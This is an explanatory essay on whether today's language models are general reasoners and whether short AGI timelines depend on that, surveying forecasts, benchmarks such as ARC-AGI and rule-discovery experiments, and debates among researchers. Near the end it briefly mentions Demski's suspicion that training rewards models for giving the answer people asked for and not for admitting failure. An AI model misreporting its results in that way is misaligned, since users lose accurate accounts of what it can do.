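# Are current deep learning models general, and do short AI timelines depend on it?

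## Two questions that are often treated as one

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability or effect. Most timelines concern the arrival of either transformative AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI). Transformative AI would affect the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. AGI could do most cognitive work about as well as capable humans, though forecasters' exact definitions differ. Someone with short timelines thinks there is a substantial probability that one of these will arrive within about ten years.

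How well today's deep learning models handle tasks unlike those in their training is a separate question from how soon an AI system of any kind will reach AGI or transform the economy. People often assume that short timelines depend on current models already being general, or nearly so, and their answers to the two questions tend to move together. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes forecasts that shortened after OpenAI released its first "reasoning" models in late 2024 and early 2025, lengthened later in 2025 and shortened again in early 2026. These swings suggest that many forecasters based their dates on their opinion of the newest model.

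### How current systems work

A neural network consists of nodes connected by weighted links. Each node takes in numbers from the nodes before it, combines them according to the weights, applies a fixed function and passes the result on. Deep learning is the training of networks with many layers of nodes. A training program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After a very large number of these adjustments, the network has skills that no one explicitly programmed.

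Nearly all current language models are based on the transformer, a network design from 2017. A transformer treats text as a sequence of short fragments. At each layer, it updates its internal description of each fragment with information from other fragments, and it computes from the text how much weight to give each one. The description of a pronoun can therefore include information from a noun several paragraphs back.

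Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next fragment of text across much of the public web. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later founded Safe Superintelligence, described the second stage, reinforcement learning, in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Developers give the model a problem, the model takes thousands or even hundreds of thousands of steps towards a solution, and a grader scores the result. That score then serves as the training signal for every step. "Large language model" (LLM) here means a network that has learned to predict text, including its later reinforcement learning, any tools developers connect to it, and its handling of images or sound. "Scaling" means improving such a system by adding data, computing power and weights to the same recipe.

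### What a forecast states

A usable timeline forecast has an event, a definition that lets an observer tell whether it has happened, a probability and a date. The blogger Scott Alexander supplies all four in *My AI Opinions* (2026). His event is AGI, which he defines as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge work jobs, and he gives it a 25 percent chance by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. He separately forecasts when AI will actually do half of those jobs. He calls the time between the two events the diffusion gap and gives it a 50 percent chance of lasting less than ten years.

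A forecast date means little without a definition of the event being forecast. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites expert surveys with a median date of 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These dates are 69 years apart, although the two events sound nearly alike.

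### Three meanings of "general"

"General" is no better behaved than "AGI". It is a matter of degree on anyone's account, but people measure the degree along different lines.

One of them is breadth and reliability over many tasks. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, imagine a large collection of tasks and a probability distribution Q over it, which fixes how much each task counts. If f(t) is a model's score on task t, between 0 and 1, then the model's generality is its expected score:

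G = E[f(t)], with t drawn from Q.

A model that fails only on the hardest tasks can have the same mean score as one that fails on trivial ones. Dhar and colleagues therefore also order the tasks by difficulty, plot the success rate at each level, and compute how widely the successes spread along the difficulty scale. Their second measure is one divided by that spread. A model that does nearly all the easy tasks and then fails abruptly scores higher on this measure than a model with scattered successes. The comparison only makes sense between models of similar overall ability, because a model that also mastered much harder tasks would have a wider spread and so a lower score. Neither formula takes into account how the model acquired its skills.

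In *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (2024), the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax uses "generality" in a different sense, to mean general reasoning, which is the ability to think carefully and precisely, step by step, including in novel situations. A system can fall short on either the precision or the novelty. If it errs on 5 percent of steps, it will complete a 15-step task only about 46 percent of the time (0.95 to the fifteenth power), however familiar the task. Or it may carry out a familiar procedure flawlessly but fail when a problem is out of distribution, meaning that it differs from the training data in a way that matters for the task. People have limits too, and hardly anyone could play seven-dimensional tic-tac-toe in their head, though its rules are simple. The definition is hard to apply to LLMs because their training data cover much of what people have written, and eggsyntax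 knows of no good account of what counts as novel for such a system.

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, defines intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as efficiency at acquiring new skills, given what the system starts with and how much experience it gets. He argues against measuring skill at a particular task because developers can produce almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. We can infer general intelligence from a person's skill at chess, since nobody is born knowing the game and the player must have used a general ability to learn it. We can't make the same inference about a machine that reached that level in a different way. Chollet also distinguishes degrees of generalization. A program that sorts new photographs of cats and dogs after seeing many labelled ones generalizes locally, while a domestic robot that could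 make coffee in any kitchen would generalize broadly. Humans can also handle tasks that share only abstract features with anything they have met before, and Chollet calls this last degree, within the range of human experience, generality. A fair test must use tasks unknown to both the system and its developers, who could otherwise prepare it for them. Sample efficiency is a narrower notion that covers only the amount of data or practice a system needs to reach a given skill.

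These measures can give very different results for the same model, as they did for OpenAI's o3. When it came out in April 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote in *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025) that he thought it was AGI, "seriously". He based this on its breadth. In a follow-up quoted in the blog post *AGI, really?* (2025), he said that it beat humans on a vast array of topics, though he granted that quite simple questions could trick it. But o3 scored 3 percent on ARC-AGI-2, according to the title of a forum post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. ARC-AGI-2 is one of a series of puzzle tests that grew out of Chollet's definition. The test taker sees a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper on the next test in the series, the designers tried the tasks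 on more than 400 untrained people to make sure that humans could solve them, and a typical ARC-AGI-2 task took about five minutes.

Later models have far exceeded 3 percent, so the example is weak evidence of what the best systems can do now. It does explain why people who agree on what a model can do still disagree about whether it is general. Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He tested it against several families of definition, and it held only under the definition based on task performance. He did the scoring alone, and nobody has yet replicated it.

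### A general model and a general method

The word "general" can also describe either a trained network or the procedure that produced it. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, is a clear example of the difference.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave a program no knowledge of a game beyond its rules. The program's neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. A search procedure uses both to find better moves, which the program plays in games against itself. Training then adjusts the network to better predict the moves found by the search and the results of those games. With essentially the same settings, the method overtook a champion chess program after four hours of training, a champion program for shogi (Japanese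 chess) in under two hours, and an earlier DeepMind system for Go after eight hours.

Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game. A network trained for chess cannot play Go well, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out. The method was general, at least across board games with known rules and a clear result, but each trained network was very narrow.

LLMs differ from this because a single trained model can translate, write code and answer medical questions. It is less clear how much of that breadth comes from one flexible ability. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng describes the work behind it as piecemeal. When a laboratory wants its model to handle a particular programming language or a niche in finance, researchers may have to find or generate, then clean, a lot of data for that domain.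 For a skill such as using a web browser, they build many simulated environments in which the model practises a narrow set of tasks. To the extent that Ng is right, part of the generality belongs to the training method and the people who apply it rather than to the trained model.

A company that can train models for new occupations cheaply enough could cover much of the economy one occupation at a time, even if each model only handles work close to its training. But if each occupation takes years of expensive preparation, the models' limited generality would cause a long delay.

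### General or not, soon or not

The two questions allow four combinations of answers, and each has defenders. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) represents the view that current models are general and timelines are short. As eggsyntax reports the argument, further scaling should bring current systems to human level, and Aschenbrenner found it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI would be able to do the job of an AI researcher.

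People tend to forget that someone can answer "general, but not soon", as Cowen does. In the post where he declared that AGI had arrived, he also said that it was not much of a social event and that people would take a long time to use it properly. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, he guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to economic growth, and he denies that this reflects pessimism about the models. *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) presents a talk in which he kept to about the same figure and attributed the limit to human bottlenecks. If growth rises from 2 percent to 2.5 percent, the economy after thirty years is about 16 percent larger than it would have been, which is far short of an industrial revolution. Cowen's answer is "not soon" only if the question is about economic transformation, because he thinks AGI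 itself has already arrived.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reach a similar conclusion in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), though they don't share Cowen's view of o3. They argue that even a system that met some agreed threshold would need many complementary innovations before industries could use it productively, and that those innovations spread only as fast as people and institutions can adapt. Physical shortages could also cause delays. Alexander lists a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028 among the reasons AGI might come later than he expects, and a shortage of electricity would have much the same effect.

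In the other two combinations, present models are not general enough. Sarah Constantin took this view early, in an essay from 2017, the year the transformer appeared. She argued that bigger versions of existing deep learning systems would not reach human-level cognition, and that if strong AI came within a hundred years or so, it would come through a conceptual breakthrough. She counted neural networks themselves as a major breakthrough and new network designs as minor ones. Her argument starts from logic. People reason with statements such as "all men are mortal", which requires a concept of "man" that stays the same when the raw data changes, for instance from small images to larger ones. Nobody knew how to give a probabilistic model such concepts. Neural networks are simplified probabilistic models, so she doubted that a very large one would acquire concepts by accident.

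Constantin acknowledged that her argument could fail if a network came to represent objects without its makers understanding how. By 2024 eggsyntax thought that LLMs did appear to build models of the world, which weakens her argument considerably. Her essay also sets no date for the breakthrough. Many later writers call such a breakthrough a "new paradigm". This report uses "new method" instead, meaning a way of building AI that differs from LLMs at least as much as LLMs differ from earlier neural networks.

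Sutskever comes closest to "not general, but soon". He told Patel that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and he does not believe that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform them. He expects systems that learn as well as humans in five to twenty years, according to *Ilya Sutskever's New Playbook for AGI*, a newsletter's summary of the interview. Only the early part of that range falls within ten years, so his timelines count as short on some readings but not on others.

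Tsvi Benson-Tilsen holds the "not general, and not soon" position and argues the sceptical side in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*. His opponent in that debate admits that his median date for superintelligence moves to decades away after conversations with Benson-Tilsen and back to single-digit years after conversations with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Ng holds a milder version. He rejects the idea that LLMs will lead to AGI in just a few years and expects "many more years of hard work", which is too vague to score as a forecast.

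Sutskever and Benson-Tilsen can agree about current models and still differ by decades on when AGI will arrive, because a judgment about LLMs doesn't settle how long it would take to find a better method. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Alexander, 2026) argues against inferring "AGI is far off" from "LLMs can never be AGI". A forecaster who is unsure whether LLMs are enough needs to estimate a date for each case and how likely each case is.

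## The case that current models are general enough for short timelines

If LLMs are enough to reach AGI, no fundamental discovery is needed, and forecasting when it will arrive mostly means estimating how fast companies can improve what they already have. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the best-known version of this argument in June 2024, in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of Situational Awareness.

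### Extrapolating from GPT-4

Aschenbrenner compares OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and its GPT-4, from 2023, to a smart high-school student. OpenAI used 3,000 to 10,000 times as much computation to train GPT-4 as GPT-2. He estimates that better algorithms developed in between also cut the computation needed for the same performance by a factor of 10 to 100. Multiplying the two gives growth in "effective compute" of 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

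He expects more computation and better algorithms each to keep adding about half an order of magnitude of effective compute a year, for a combined tenfold annual increase. His best guess is that effective compute will grow about 100,000-fold between GPT-4 and the end of 2027. He argues that if growth of that size took models from the level of a preschooler to that of a high-school student, another increase of the same size could produce a system that outperforms people with PhDs.

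Aschenbrenner also counted "unhobbling" as a source of progress, by which he meant removing obvious handicaps from a model that already has the underlying ability. The GPT-4 base model succeeded on 5 percent of a set of tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The version that OpenAI released succeeded on 20 percent, and better training, tools and software around the same base model raised this to nearly 40 percent. Aschenbrenner also pointed out that models in 2024 could think coherently for only the equivalent of a few human minutes. He guessed that a little reinforcement learning might teach them to catch their own mistakes and keep going. OpenAI released its first reasoning model about three months later, which supports his guess.

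He admits the error bars are large. Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on over 15 trillion fragments of text, while a large public copy of the web held about 30 trillion after duplicates were removed. Repeating the same text stops helping after about 16 passes. He thinks companies will probably find a way around the shortage, but he also sees "a very real chance things stall out".

A less obvious weakness is the comparison with schoolchildren. Researchers can estimate effective compute, but there is no known way to convert it into years of schooling. A teenager who passes an exam can usually do many things the exam doesn't cover, and it isn't clear that this is true of a model with the same marks. Chollet's objection to inferring general intelligence from a machine's skill at chess applies here too. The extrapolation only leads to an AI researcher if the models' exam results reflect a general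 ability.

### How eggsyntax's view changed

In the same month, eggsyntax argued in *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* that forecasts like Aschenbrenner's depend on this. If LLMs can't do some kinds of reasoning, another hundredfold or so of scaling won't help, and tools and surrounding software can't make up for it, then AGI is at least one significant breakthrough away. The delay follows only if all three conditions hold. At the time, eggsyntax gave a 65 percent chance that LLMs with tools would become able to do original AI research, but wasn't willing to bet on that number.

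Five months later, *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024) raised that estimate to 80 percent. The main reason was a result in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024). Valmeekam and colleagues, known sceptics, found that OpenAI's o1-preview solved about half of a set of disguised block-stacking puzzles that nearly all earlier LLMs had failed to solve. The comparison was not quite fair, since o1-preview uses much more computation on each answer. This mattered little to eggsyntax, because the question was whether LLMs could reason generally at all.

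By the time of *General Reasoning in LLMs*, an overview of the series of posts, eggsyntax considered the question answered. The overview gives an 85 percent chance that LLMs will contribute meaningfully to AI research and an 80 percent chance that they will reach AGI, defined as handling most cognitive tasks as well as most people.

Both figures assume that progress continues as expected, without a data wall or an unexpected shortage of computing power, so they leave out the possibility that Aschenbrenner thought might stop progress. The definition of AGI is also less demanding than his, since most people couldn't do an AI researcher's job. Most importantly, both figures are about how far LLMs can go and include no date, so a forecaster still needs something like Aschenbrenner's growth rates to say when.

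### Skills that nobody trained for

The most direct evidence of generality is that LLMs have picked up skills their developers weren't aiming for. As far as eggsyntax knows, nobody predicted that models trained mostly on English text would be able to translate. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), machine learning researcher Nicholas Carlini describes language models that were trained on chess games between weak players and went on to play at a higher level than any of those games. Aschenbrenner cites Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which learned a language that isn't on the internet from a dictionary and grammar materials in its prompt.

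A plausible explanation for such transfer, which eggsyntax attributes to Sutskever, is that text is a product of people and the world they live in, so a network that predicts it very well has to learn something about both. Researchers have found, for example, that models trained only on text form internal representations of globes and game boards.

Some of these examples are stronger than others. The "mostly English" training text still included some other languages, and probably some translations. The chess result may come from averaging: weak players make different mistakes, so a model that plays the most common move in each position will avoid many of them, but it is still only playing chess. Learning a new language is stronger evidence, although Gemini had presumably been trained on many other grammars and dictionaries. Even a sceptic like Andrew Ng grants in *Large Language Models Are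 General — But Not That General* that LLMs are a more general form of intelligence than earlier technology. As companies train their models on more skills, it becomes harder to find a skill that nobody trained for.

### The record of failed predictions

People have often said that LLMs would never do something, only for the next model to do it. In 2021 the best models solved about 5 percent of MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. Its designers thought scaling alone would be impractical and that progress would probably need new algorithms. Aschenbrenner recounts that models reached 50 percent by mid-2022 and over 90 percent by 2024. Nearly all the sceptical evidence that eggsyntax found most convincing in June 2024 no longer held for the best models four months later.

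Around 2021 Carlini was himself a sceptic, fairly certain that a model trained to predict the next word could not stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. He now points out that physics rules out a tower to the moon, but nobody has found a comparable law for LLMs. People have claimed that LLMs can't learn from a handful of examples, can't do better than their training data, and can't reason beyond a fixed number of steps. Carlini considers each claim already partly wrong. He thought producing new knowledge might be the last barrier, though he found it hard to define. In February 2026 the organisers of First Proof posted ten mathematical problems whose solutions had not been published. LLMs collectively solved at least six, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, although the project had no formal grading process.

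This record is hard to interpret because companies can train models on the failures that sceptics publish. *AI in 2025* (2025) attributes some of that year's gains to explicit optimisation for the tasks in question. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) describes a biologist who expected AI to struggle with deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied, "we could easily train for that". He may well have been right, but a model that needs separate training for each such task is less general than one that learns it on the job. If companies repair failures one by one, sceptics will keep losing their bets whether or not the models are becoming more general. Better evidence would be success on problems that nobody could have prepared for, or training on one task that also improves performance on unrelated ones.

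Sceptics have been bad at locating the limit, but that doesn't mean that there is none. Carlini still believes that something fundamental will get in the way of LLMs, though he says he has "no earthly idea" what it is. In March 2025 he thought that AGI within three years and a five-year plateau were both possible.

### What a transformer can compute

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of successive operations before it produces the next fragment of text. Some problems need more, which is one argument for doubting that these models are general. But a model can write down an intermediate result, read it back and continue from there. The text serves as working memory, and each new fragment gives the network another pass through all its layers.

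Theorists have proved that writing out steps makes a large difference to what a transformer can do. The June 2024 post cites *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* as showing that a transformer that does this can, in principle, reason generally. A later note adds *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, which extends the point to LLMs. A computationally universal system can carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory.

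These results show that suitable weights or prompts exist. As eggsyntax also says, this only means that the architecture doesn't make general reasoning impossible. Training adjusts the weights towards better predictions and higher rewards, and the proofs don't imply that it will find weights that reason well in unfamiliar situations. An ordinary laptop is also universal, apart from its limited memory, but it can't do anything intelligent until someone writes the program.

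### Small errors over many steps

Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two AI researchers, offered a simpler explanation for LLMs' failures at long problems in a discussion with Dwarkesh Patel. They suggested that the models can do each step but aren't reliable enough to do all of them in a row. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, it completes n steps with probability

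P = pⁿ.

Raising the per-step success rate p from 95 to 99 percent lifts the success rate on a 15-step task from about 46 percent to about 86 percent. A model has an even chance of completing a task of about 14 steps when p is 95 percent, 69 steps at 99 percent and 693 steps at 99.9 percent. Each time the error rate falls by a factor of ten, the model can handle tasks about ten times as long. A model that seems incapable of long projects may therefore need only better accuracy at things it can already do, which scaling has tended to provide. Learning to correct mistakes has the same effect. If a model makes an error on 5 percent of steps but corrects four out of five of those errors, its effective error rate is 1 percent.

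The formula assumes that all steps are about equally hard, and the argument fails if they aren't. Suppose a task has fourteen routine steps, each of which the model gets right 99 percent of the time, and one step that requires a new idea, which it gets right 10 percent of the time. The model will succeed in fewer than 9 percent of attempts. Making the routine steps perfect would only raise this to 10 percent.

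eggsyntax supports the optimistic reading with METR's finding that LLM reliability improves fairly predictably over time. If so, LLMs will probably become reliable at tasks they now do unreliably. This argument covers only tasks at which they sometimes succeed, so it matters whether they ever succeed when the difficult step is finding something new.

### Numberwang and later experiments

*Numberwang*, a pilot experiment that eggsyntax and a collaborator published in January 2025, tested this with a small imitation of scientific research. They adapted a task by the psychologist Peter Wason in which participants must discover a hidden rule about lists of numbers. One rule was that each list must contain an odd number of odd numbers. The model was given three lists that obeyed the rule, stated its hypotheses and proposed five new lists. It was then told which of these obeyed the rule, and could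 continue for up to 19 rounds before giving a final answer.

Eleven LLMs each tried ten rules. Four models found none of them and five found one. OpenAI's o1-preview found three and Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet found four, though Sonnet found only three on each of two reruns. On average, the models found 11 percent of the rules. In about a quarter of cases, mostly with smaller models, the model couldn't produce an answer in the required format. Otherwise the main problem was that models tried to confirm their hypotheses instead of refuting them, despite repeated instructions. Some added special cases to a failing hypothesis when they should have dropped it. In one run, o1-preview concluded that any list of at least two integers was acceptable. The actual rule was that the number of items had to be prime, so any list of four integers would refute its answer.

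The experimenters called the result ambiguous, which seems right. Most models failed, but the two best did noticeably better than the rest. The test used only ten rules, with one conversation per model for each, and some of the rules had probably appeared in the training data. The experimenters had also refined their prompt largely with Sonnet, which may have helped that model. The comparison with humans was also weak. Only about 20 percent of Wason's participants found his rule, but he had deliberately given them a misleading example. The experimenters solved all four rounds they informally played against each other.

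For the main experiment, the team planned to randomly generate worlds that no model could have read about, with invented names for objects, properties and operations. An object called a zorple might have a "zibblosity" that doubles whenever someone "splorficates" it. The model would choose experiments, and a program would report the results. According to a short summary in *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs*, leading LLMs could work out such laws, "although not yet reliably". The summary gives no success rates, and as of December 2025 eggsyntax had yet to publish the full account. These missing details matter because much of eggsyntax's confidence is based on this experiment.

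Other groups have since run similar tests. *BlackBoxQuery BBQ-Bench*, by Wu, Zhang and Zhang, had models identify a hidden function by choosing inputs and observing the outputs, and recent LLMs did better than the human participants. Hugging Face's *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?* had models look for the hidden rule in a card game and decide when to commit to a guess. All the models were overconfident, which lowered their scores.

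A harder test removes the instruction to look for a rule. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, put 12 models into simulated rooms where one law of physics had changed. In one room, any push or throw briefly stopped a force on a red ball. The models could move objects and build instruments, but nobody told them that anything was unusual. A discovery counted only if the model described the law correctly and its experiments supported the report. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 16.7 percent of runs, and the other 11 models made none.

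The gap between the models is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 described the law correctly in 16.7 percent of runs, compared with 19.0 percent for Astra, but none of its reports passed the check on evidence. The judge was another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, so its standards for a well-supported report may have favoured Astra.

Astra's failures don't fit the reliability argument well. Its reports passed the evidence check 97.6 percent of the time, so unsupported claims were rarely the problem. It usually reached a true but incomplete conclusion and stopped after about 40 turns, even when Yang and colleagues raised the limit from 100 turns to 500. When they told it to look for altered laws and gave it a clue about each room, its discovery rate rose to 28.6 percent.

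## The case that the models are not general and short timelines fall with them

Sceptics about short timelines often claim both that LLMs lack something general intelligence needs and that, apart from the success of LLMs, there is no good reason to expect AGI soon. They need both claims to conclude that AGI is far off, since researchers might otherwise find the missing ingredient soon or turn out not to need it.

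### Stored solutions

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills, and in 2024 he applied this definition to LLMs. On his account, training stores an enormous number of solution patterns in the network, and the model answers a prompt by retrieving and combining some of them. For example, a model that has seen thousands of worked long divisions may store something like a procedure for long division, which it can apply to new numbers. Chollet doubts that the model can put together a new procedure when nothing it has stored fits. If he is right, companies that fix known failures with new training examples are only giving the model more patterns.

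This argument depends on how freely a model can combine the pieces it has stored. Every new computer program is a combination of known instructions, and most proofs combine known steps. If a model could combine its stored pieces freely and check which combinations worked, retrieving and inventing would differ little in practice. Chollet must therefore claim that LLMs can combine pieces only in limited ways, and experiments can test that claim.

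In *A Bear Case*, from March 2025, the AI safety researcher Thane Ruthenis gives a more detailed picture, using a map of all possible problems. A person's abilities cover whole regions of the map, so anyone who can do one task can also do a very similar one. Ruthenis thinks an LLM's abilities are more like scattered points, each with a small neighbourhood around it, and that the points are problems whose solutions appear in the training data. On this view, the models seem more general than they are because people have a poor idea of what the data contain. Humans have strange gaps in their abilities too, as people often reply, but these gaps rarely fall between two nearly identical tasks.

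Ruthenis also thinks users do some of the work they credit to the model. Someone who brainstorms with an LLM picks out the promising suggestions and ignores the rest. Ruthenis believes LLMs on their own choose the good ideas no more often than chance, even though picking takes little effort and so seems easy for a model to learn.

He is less convincing when he argues that the crude agent programs of early 2023 would have revealed any real autonomy in LLMs. Those programs ran a language model in a loop and let it choose its own next steps. Small errors compound over many steps, so the programs would have almost always failed even if the model had the relevant ability but was unreliable.

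### Ideas of one's own

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Benson-Tilsen more specifically identifies what is missing as the ability to originate ideas rather than copy them. A child who works out what a chair is before learning the word has originated the concept, even though everyone around them already had it. Benson-Tilsen thinks children do most of their learning this way, whereas LLMs mostly take over concepts that people have already put into text. He thinks people who ask whether AGI is close are really asking about the ability to originate ideas.

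Benson-Tilsen doubts that more text will supply this ability. Mathematicians publish finished proofs and leave out the false starts and the many small judgments that led them to drop one approach and try another, so the written record contains very little of the thinking process. He also compares AI training with evolution. Natural selection acted on whole lives, so it could favour a genetic change whose benefits took twenty years to appear. AI training mostly scores short tasks, and he expects it to produce systems that are good at short tasks with clear results and much worse at other things.

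Some evidence from 2026 is hard to reconcile with the strongest versions of this view. Willison (2026) quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had been working on an open problem for several weeks when he learned that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had solved it. Knuth praised the result as an advance in "automatic deduction and creative problem solving". If the problem was open, the model presumably had no finished solution to copy. But Knuth had already identified the problem and formed a conjecture about it. Benson-Tilsen could reply that he was asking instead for a model to come up with interesting concepts of its own.

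The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks need to be combined with systems that use explicit symbols and rules, and that AI needs a proper model of the world. This resembles Constantin's worry in 2017 that networks would not acquire stable concepts. In a September 2025 essay in the *New York Times*, Marcus treated the disappointing launch of OpenAI's GPT-5 as a sign that scaling was failing. *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), by the blogger Zvi, responds that GPT-5 seemed a small step because OpenAI had released several better models since GPT-4. The improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was major, as the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had been, and took a similar amount of time. This is a good answer to the claim that progress had stalled, but it doesn't settle whether the models need symbols, since scores can rise for a long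 time without the models gaining what Marcus says they lack.

*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six areas where current models fall short: hierarchical planning (breaking a large goal into smaller ones), continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. According to the paper, LLMs have made no progress on any of them. That is too strong, at least for reliability, which METR found has improved fairly steadily. If ordinary scaling produced that improvement, the other five may not all need separate breakthroughs.

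### How good an imitation has to be

Ruthenis returned to the subject in September 2025, in a comment on Zvi's post. He had spent several months using OpenAI's o3 for mathematics and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 for programming, and both had seemed to understand less than he expected. He was more confident than ever that LLMs would not become AGI, but he gave about a 20 percent chance to scenarios in which they transform the world or destroy humanity.

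He explained this with a thought experiment about an infinitely large flowchart that lists, for every possible sequence of observations, what a general intelligence would do next. Anyone who followed it would behave exactly like a general intelligence, although the flowchart has nothing like the internal workings of one. An enormous but finite flowchart would only approximate that behaviour, and the approximation would quickly get worse as the flowchart shrank.

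Ruthenis thinks LLMs are also approximations of this kind. He compares them to Cyc, a project that tried to build AI by writing common-sense knowledge by hand. Cyc had accumulated about 30 million statements after 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million, and it is still not a general intelligence. Ruthenis admits that training a network is far more efficient than writing rules by hand. He thinks a large enough LLM could imitate general intelligence well enough to be dangerous, but expects growth in computing power to end before anyone can build one.

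This makes the first claim less decisive. Even if LLMs are never general in the way people are, timelines still depend on how good an approximation companies can afford, and nobody knows how much computing power an adequate one would need. Ruthenis says if METR's trend continues until models can do tasks that take a person more than a month, LLMs may become transformative within the decade, perhaps by automating AI research.

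### Whether anything else supports a short forecast

The second claim came up in a 2025 discussion of the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes's view that AGI will come from a more brain-like method. One commenter objected that people had very short timelines only because LLMs had succeeded. Neuroscience is quite an old field, the commenter argued, and it has not found the brain's core algorithm, if there is one. If LLMs stalled after showing some intelligent behaviour, that would not mean researchers were one simple insight away from the rest. The commenter thought this would be a big relief.

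This plausibly explains how people arrived at their forecasts, which have tended to move with each new generation of models. But there could be good reasons for a short forecast even if most forecasters have never relied on them. Another participant pointed to the falling price of computing power and put the chance of AGI in the next decade at around 20 percent even if current progress fizzled out. The sceptic then said they might not disagree. Accepting that figure would be a large concession, because 20 percent is a substantial probability for an event of this size.

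An October 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum went much further and put the chance of AGI by 2032 at significantly less than 0.1 percent. Its demanding definition of AGI required a system to learn from data at least as efficiently as people do. The post argued that LLMs will not scale to AGI, and that a better method, even if someone discovered it soon, was extremely unlikely to go from first idea to working AGI within seven years.

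One reason was the cost of experiments. By a common estimate, the brain performs about 10¹⁸ operations per second, roughly as many as each of the world's three fastest supercomputers. If AGI needs that much computation, most researchers with unproven ideas can't afford to test them. The author added in the discussion that funding for unusual ideas is also hard to get.

A critic replied that LLMs themselves had advanced greatly in seven years. In 2018 they were the subject of a paper or two, and hardly anyone took them seriously. By 2025 companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on them, and they could solve new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Anyone who predicted this in 2018 would have sounded absurd. The critic suggested starting from about even odds that a new method could reach AGI in seven years or less.

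The author answered that LLMs were still not AGI after those seven years, and gave examples of slower progress. About four decades passed between the invention of backpropagation, the standard way to work out how to adjust a network's weights, and the image-recognition system that made deep learning famous. Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer, published a plan for human-level AI in 2022 and said in 2024 that reaching it would take at least another decade and probably much longer. But the author admitted to basing "extremely unlikely" on an intuition about how fast AI progresses.

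A few slow examples can't justify a probability close to zero when there is also a fast one. We also can't know when the seven years begin. The critic pointed out that the method that replaces LLMs might already have been in obscure papers for ten years, in which case much of the slow early work would be done. The examples do make it unlikely that AGI would follow within months of a new idea, but a ten-year forecast doesn't depend on that.

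The post also lists failed predictions by optimists. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, expected AI to take over radiologists' work by 2021. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. Zvi, who takes short timelines seriously, estimated that the true figure six months later was about 40 percent. These failures are good reason to discount confident dates from the industry, but they are weak evidence about how long an unknown method would take, since both predictions were about how quickly existing methods would spread and improve.

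### Benson-Tilsen's debate with Demski

The most careful examination of both claims is the July 2025 dialogue between Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, who also works on AI safety. At the start, Demski thought there was a 50 to 60 percent chance of AGI by 2030. Benson-Tilsen thought there was less than a 4 percent chance that work at companies like OpenAI would produce it by then.

They agreed on a lot. Demski accepted that the LLMs of the time did badly at novel tasks, needed far more data than people, and couldn't do many things that a human with the same knowledge could. He had found that an LLM could explain category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, without any mistake he could find, but made basic errors when he asked it to apply the theory in a slightly new way. When he asked it to prove a new theorem, it usually assumed what it was supposed to prove. In his experience, these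 errors persisted in newer models and only became harder to spot.

Demski suspected that training was partly the cause, since it rewards models for giving people the answer they asked for and not for admitting they can't find one. If so, better training could fix the problem. He also considered that LLMs may only be able to handle problems very close to those they have seen, which would support Benson-Tilsen's view.

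Demski's first argument resembled Aschenbrenner's comparison of successive models with schoolchildren and students. Demski added that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped at about human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that it would not be a coincidence, because humans wrote the training data. Demski conceded that this defeated the argument as he had stated it.

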